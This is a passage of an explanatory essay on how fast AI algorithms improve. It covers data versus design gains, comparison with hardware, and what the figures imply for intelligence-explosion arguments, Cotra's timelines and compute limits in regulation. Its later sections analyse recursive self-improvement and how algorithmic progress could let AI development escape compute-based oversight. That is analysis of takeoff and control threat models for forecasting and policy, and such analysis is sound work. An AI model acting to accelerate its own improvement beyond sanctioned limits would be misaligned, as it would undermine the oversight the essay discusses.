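These estimates rest on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline results. A small error in the slope becomes large over that range, and better tuning might improve the LSTM's scaling. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the slopes by 25 percent, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The 88 percent could also be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one of them.

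### Why recent estimates are higher

The estimates so far mostly cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now put much of their effort into post-training, for example by rewarding a model for solving problems correctly. Estimates that include some of the gains from post-training are higher.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one capability scale covering 179 models. They then looked at model families, such as Meta's Llama 2, whose members share algorithms and data but differ in compute. This let them measure k, the number of points gained per unit of log compute when the algorithm stays the same. The leading models gained a further 0.297 points a year that compute didn't explain. With an average k of 0.168, the yearly gain in efficiency is

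exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Dividing by k inside an exponential makes the estimate unstable. It was a factor of 4 per year using Llama 2 and 20 using Llama 3.1, and the full range was 1 to 50. The researchers also had to assume, for lack of data, that gains do not depend on scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues reject.

Scher (2025), from MIRI, gives an even higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before. The median gain in compute efficiency was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The gains ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold across capability levels, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was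 unreliable. Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Catching up is easier than moving ahead, partly because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output, a technique called distillation. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. This is algorithmic progress by Grace's definition, but the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

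Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithmic progress makes training 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. This covered all training, including post-training, and he said his numbers could easily change from day to day. As one check, he compared GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model that used about the same training compute and did much better on a broad knowledge test. The comparison implied a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. That check and the controlled experiments both support the lower part of his interval, though neither captures much of the gain from post-training.

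The agreement among several estimates near 3- or 4-fold a year is weak evidence for that rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them measure quite different things: two concern the cost of training a model, and one concerns the cost of running it.

### Better data or better algorithms?

Ho found his own figure of 10 times a year hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the later model's training about a million times as efficient, but their algorithms do not look different enough for that. Scale may explain part of the discrepancy, but Ho thought most of the progress came from better data.

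Beren Millidge had made this argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for whatever improvement remains after they subtract the effect of more compute, much as Grace did with hardware. In machine learning, that remainder includes the effect of better training data. Developers once used raw web pages and now filter them heavily, generate text for particular skills and pay specialist companies for examples.

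The most direct test is Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose a public model design and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using different combinations of design and text. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12-fold gain, while replacing the model design gave a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, data contributed about two-thirds of the combined gain.

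Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, judging by test scores. But the measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying 12 by 3.7.

The result may not carry over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering helps it more. Much research on model design has gone into keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which helps little at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The experiment also left out synthetic data. Still, the experiment is good evidence that, at least at small scale, a large part of measured "algorithmic" progress does not come from better learning procedures.

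### Comparing algorithms with chips

Grace compared algorithmic progress with improvements in hardware. Many discussions of AI instead compare it with the growth of training compute, which has come mainly from developers spending more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts that growth at about 5 times a year for the models that use the most compute. An algorithmic gain of 2.7 times a year is about 0.6 as fast, measured in doublings, but this ratio doesn't confirm Grace's finding because it includes the growth in spending.

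Hernandez and Brown made this distinction in 2020. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while doubling every two years would have increased it only 8-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives more recent estimates, with compute per dollar growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year and investment in hardware by a factor of about 2.5. The compute-per-dollar figure is the relevant one here, although it is a six-decade average.

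*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a lower figure from a second study by Gundlach and colleagues. They estimate that the price of running a model that achieves a given test score fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year because of hardware and about 3 a year because of algorithms. Measured in doublings, algorithms improved about four times as fast as hardware. This comparison is similar to Grace's, but it concerns the cost of using models, which distillation can greatly reduce.

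Dividing the logarithm of each yearly gain by the logarithm of hardware's gives ratios on the same scale as Grace's 0.5 to 1:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Ratio if hardware improves 1.5× a year | Ratio if hardware improves 1.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model design only, 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.24× | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model design and data, 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 1.3 | 2.0 |
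| Language models, reconstructed from experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Language models, statistical fit, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Combined benchmarks, 2025 | 6× | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 5.7 | 8.8 |

Only the first row's ratio is within Grace's range, and it covers only model design in small training runs. Including better data raises the ratio above 1, and the larger ratios further down also include gains that appear only in large runs or in post-training. For the leading models, algorithms and data together have very probably improved faster than chips, perhaps several times as fast when measured in doublings. But some of that improvement depended on developers increasing their budgets. As a rough guide to how much the budgets mattered, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that training compute at the frontier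 grew nearly 5,000-fold, while the algorithmic improvements that developers shared raised efficiency 7.5-fold.

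## Arguments built on the finding: takeoff, timelines and compute limits

MIRI wanted Grace's data for an argument about takeoff, the period in which AI might go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. One version of the argument starts from her finding:

1. Algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware.
2. They could keep improving if hardware stood still.
3. AI systems could do the research that improves them.
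4. The returns to this research are high enough for each improvement to bring the next one sooner.

Together these premises imply a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates rapidly without more hardware. Such an explosion could be very fast because a developer can use a better program almost at once, while new chips and data centers take years to build.

The first premise is roughly true of the areas Grace studied, and it probably understates the pace for leading AI models, at least if better training data counts as software. The evidence that AI can do the research has become much stronger since 2013. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026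 to 26 percent in August. They also note that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Most of the disagreement is about whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware and whether the returns are high enough.

Grace made only a cautious inference about timing. She wrote that if the record showed algorithms reliably doubling in quality every six months to five years, "we might expect an intelligence explosion to take half a year ...". This equates the whole explosion with a single doubling. But doubling at a fixed interval, such as every two years, is only steady exponential growth. The length of an explosion also depends on how quickly the later doublings get shorter, which could not be inferred from her data.

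### Could algorithms improve without better hardware?

The economist Robin Hanson, responding to a draft of Grace's report in 2013, thought it odd that algorithms and hardware should improve at matching rates. Huge companies make chips, mostly through their own closely coordinated research, while algorithms come from many small groups that copy one another and stick to their own problems. Hanson doubted that the rates match because digital technologies in general improve quickly, since he could think of many that don't. He also considered whether better algorithms drive progress in chips, but that was not what he had heard about the industry.

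Hanson favored the reverse explanation, that hardware drives algorithms. Researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas that they can't explore until computers are fast enough. He later added that people may already know of a better algorithm but have to wait for machines large enough to justify its overhead. In either case, algorithmic progress would slow when hardware progress did, and an AI confined to its existing chips would have less room to improve itself. Single processors had nearly stopped getting faster while parallel machines kept growing, so Hanson predicted that algorithms that run in parallel would keep improving at their old pace and the others would fall behind.

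Some of the record fits this explanation, such as the 2012 ImageNet winner and the neural-network Go programs, which needed modern chips for training. But the coincidence that puzzled Hanson looks weaker now. Sherry and Thompson's survey found that algorithm families improve at very different rates, so most of them have no match with hardware to explain. A mathematician can also prove, without running it, that a sorting method takes fewer steps. Hanson's explanation is most plausible where researchers work by trial and error, as they do in machine learning. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest into experiments.

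The modern form of Hanson's argument concerns improvements, such as the Transformer, that help more at larger scale. If these improvements produced most of the measured efficiency gain, much of that gain would have been unavailable on fixed hardware. Anson Ho calls this a compute bottleneck in his February 2026 survey for Epoch AI. He quotes an OpenAI researcher who found that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. Josephson similarly reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find and validate.

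One answer is that a fixed stock of hardware can still be large. A company that stopped buying chips today could still do very large training runs. If its AI researchers found a successor to the Transformer, it would immediately get the gains that appear at large scale and miss only the extra gain from scaling further. Ho accepts that such discoveries are possible, as are many smaller ones that work equally well at any scale, but he suspects they are hard to make, since otherwise people would have made them already.

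Better data is a more convincing answer. In Patel and Han's experiment, newer training text brought most of the gain without any increase in compute. Ho also observes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. AI systems can produce some of this data themselves. Chan and colleagues describe how a model can attempt mathematics or programming problems, check the results and learn from the successes. Much of AI research offers similarly quick feedback, while biology often depends on slower laboratory experiments. Hanson's explanation is therefore a good reason to expect slower software progress on fixed chips, but the progress from data makes a complete halt unlikely.

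### The returns to research

Even if software can keep improving, the improvements may get harder to find faster than AI can add researchers. Let R be the total research effort that has ever gone into a field and A the efficiency of its algorithms. The standard model, simplified a little, is

A ∝ R^r.

Doubling the total effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and the exponent r is called the returns to research. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each year grows in proportion to A:

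dR/dt ∝ A ∝ R^r.

If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and in the equation R becomes infinite at a finite date. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. At r = 0.5, it takes twice as long.

The model also shows that Grace's estimate of an explosion's length is incomplete. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the previous one. At r = 1.2 that factor is 0.89, and the infinite series of doublings takes about nine times as long as the first. At r = 1.9 the factor is 0.72 and the series takes about 3.6 times as long. If the first doubling takes between six months and five years, the explosion would take about 5 to 46 years at r = 1.2 and about 2 to 18 years at r = 1.9. The explosion could be much quicker if the switch to AI researchers shortens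 the first doubling. Chan and colleagues calculate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

Performance records alone cannot determine r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Suppose algorithms in two fields both double in efficiency every two years, but total effort doubles every year in the first field and every four years in the second. Then r is 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second. Despite the identical performance records, if AI did the research, progress would slow down in the first field and accelerate in the second. Grace collected mostly performance data because effort is hard to measure. She noted that even when a chess program belongs to one person, it is unclear how much time that person spends on it or how many of the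 ideas come from other programmers.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) adds data on effort for several fields, including four that Grace had covered:

| Field | Estimated returns to research (r) |
|---|---|
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | 0.825 |
| Linear programming | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| SAT solvers | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Computer vision | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 to 3.7 |

The ranges are 90 percent intervals, and the chess figure is a central estimate. Chess has the best data, and its estimate is below 1, though the researchers could not rule out that progress attracts effort as well as resulting from it. The range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1, although Grace's competition data show them improving more slowly than hardware. A field can have slow progress and high returns if its research effort grows even more slowly. So the comparison with hardware, which made Grace's report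 well known, is very little evidence of whether an explosion would happen.

For AI research, Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, first used the number of published papers as their measure of effort. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty on both sides of 1. They then tried data from OpenAI. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. They put the yearly logarithmic growth rates at about 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for research compute and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort. That gives

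r ≈ 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

Both measures of effort are incomplete. A count of language papers would miss work in other fields, such as the computer vision research that largely inspired the "residual connections" used in transformers. OpenAI's budget doesn't include the academic work it draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

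Compute for experiments could change the answer much more. If the number of chips is fixed, the number of AI researchers could grow, but their compute for experiments would not. In a simple formula where compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), a 26 percent increase. It is then r/3 that has to exceed 1, and Ho and Whitfill point out that all their estimates of it are below 1.

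Nobody knows whether that formula is right. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers another with a stricter compute limit, under which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Progress could not accelerate forever, but a year's worth could still happen in 12 days. The available data don't settle which formula is right. Ho and Whitfill describe a study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu in which researchers and compute could replace each other fairly easily. But when the study assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, adding more of one had almost no effect without more of the other.

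In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, pointed out that estimates of r assumed a conservative rate of software progress, threefold a year. Ho now thinks the rate is about tenfold a year and expects this correction to raise r several-fold. The increase may be smaller, because r depends on the logarithm of the rate, and ln 10 is only 2.1 times ln 3. With the same effort figures, the OpenAI estimate rises from 0.96 to 2.0, and dividing by three for limited compute lowers it to 0.67. Ho also thinks existing estimates attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs, which inflates r. He considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but still gives about a 15 percent chance to a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year.

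A high r might not be enough even with plenty of compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that the usual models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar delays, since each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, and a million AI researchers would need to avoid repeating one another's work.

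Better tools can raise this limit, so Trammell asks how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the usual result holds. If they fall behind it but still outpace the technology, an explosion happens more slowly. If they improve more slowly than the technology, automation may produce faster exponential growth without continuing acceleration. In his model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping.

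Full automation may also be slow to arrive. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, long-run research capacity depends on the slower of two processes: growth in effective compute and shrinkage in the set of tasks that only humans can do. Some easy gains, such as those from removing duplicated text from training data, have also already been used up.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close current systems are to sustaining their own acceleration. That would require a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reports puts the figure at about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and it seems to be rising. This estimate is more relevant than Grace's data because it measures how much AI contributes to AI research.

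### Cotra's forecast of AI timelines

Ajeya Cotra also used Grace's figures in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, one of the best-known forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of the time. She based her estimates on biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. She then projected algorithmic efficiency, the price of compute and spending on it to estimate when someone could afford the training run.

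Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on how quickly the compute needed for a task had halved in Grace's report and in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition. She assumed slower progress, with a halving time of about two and a half years, because both sources covered narrow problems with clear benchmarks that many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had built a transformative system, so researchers couldn't measure how efficiently they were training one, and progress would have to carry over from other tasks.

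One reader objected that Grace's areas were poor evidence about AI progress. Researchers in SAT solving or factoring refine solutions to a well-defined problem, while AI research may depend more on new ways of framing a problem and on simple new designs. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low, because new designs could arrive rarely or could bring much larger gains than decades of refinement.

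Later estimates suggest that Cotra assumed too little algorithmic progress. If a training run needs 10,000 times more compute than anyone can afford, algorithmic progress alone would close the gap in 33 years with a halving time of two and a half years, or in 18 years with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. It would take 8.4 years if efficiency tripled every year, and four if it rose tenfold every year. Ho writes that Cotra's low assumption may have made her original median of around 2050 more than a decade too late, as the writer Scott Alexander had argued. Ho also writes that her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

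However, inserting the newer rates into Cotra's forecast could overcorrect, because she projected spending and algorithmic efficiency separately. If part of the measured efficiency gain appears only when training runs grow, that part depends on spending continuing to rise. A forecast in which budgets level off should then also use a lower rate of algorithmic progress.

### Limits on training compute

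Governments that want to regulate the most capable AI models need a way to identify them, and training compute is easier to measure in advance than capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Both laws impose duties such as publishing safety information. MIRI researchers have proposed a much stricter international agreement that would prohibit training above a set limit.

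A fixed compute limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could reach it with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, the upper estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, that would take about seven months.

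Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, uses this range of 3 to 60 times a year to argue that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. They would first have to lower the limit and then monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks that compute-based regulation would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. For a rough idea of when that might happen, suppose such a chip performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and runs for a year, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. The last column gives the time until it could match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today:

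| Yearly efficiency gain | Until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Until one chip is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 26 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 9.5 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 4.5 years |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.5 years |

The first row matters because efficiency gains are probably smaller for developers with little compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Gundlach and colleagues' results as efficiency gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier, for pretraining alone. An improvement that helps only in very large runs doesn't help a developer with one chip. If these rates hold, a compute limit would keep constraining small developers for much longer than the frontier estimates imply.

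The 60-fold rate includes gains from distilling larger models, so it could drop if large training runs were banned and developers had no new large models to copy. The slower rates are therefore better for judging a strict ban. The European and Californian laws now in force allow large runs, so small developers can keep learning from larger models, and the faster rates are better for judging those laws.

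Lawmakers can also revise a limit. The AI Act provides for the European Commission to change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But a lower limit covers more harmless models and smaller companies, and enforcing a prohibition at that limit means inspecting more computers. Barnett therefore argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well, perhaps by tracking the relatively few people able to advance the frontier. Such restrictions would be far less effective once AI could do the research. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, so a group with a copy could use it to look for better algorithms without a training run large enough to reach the limit.
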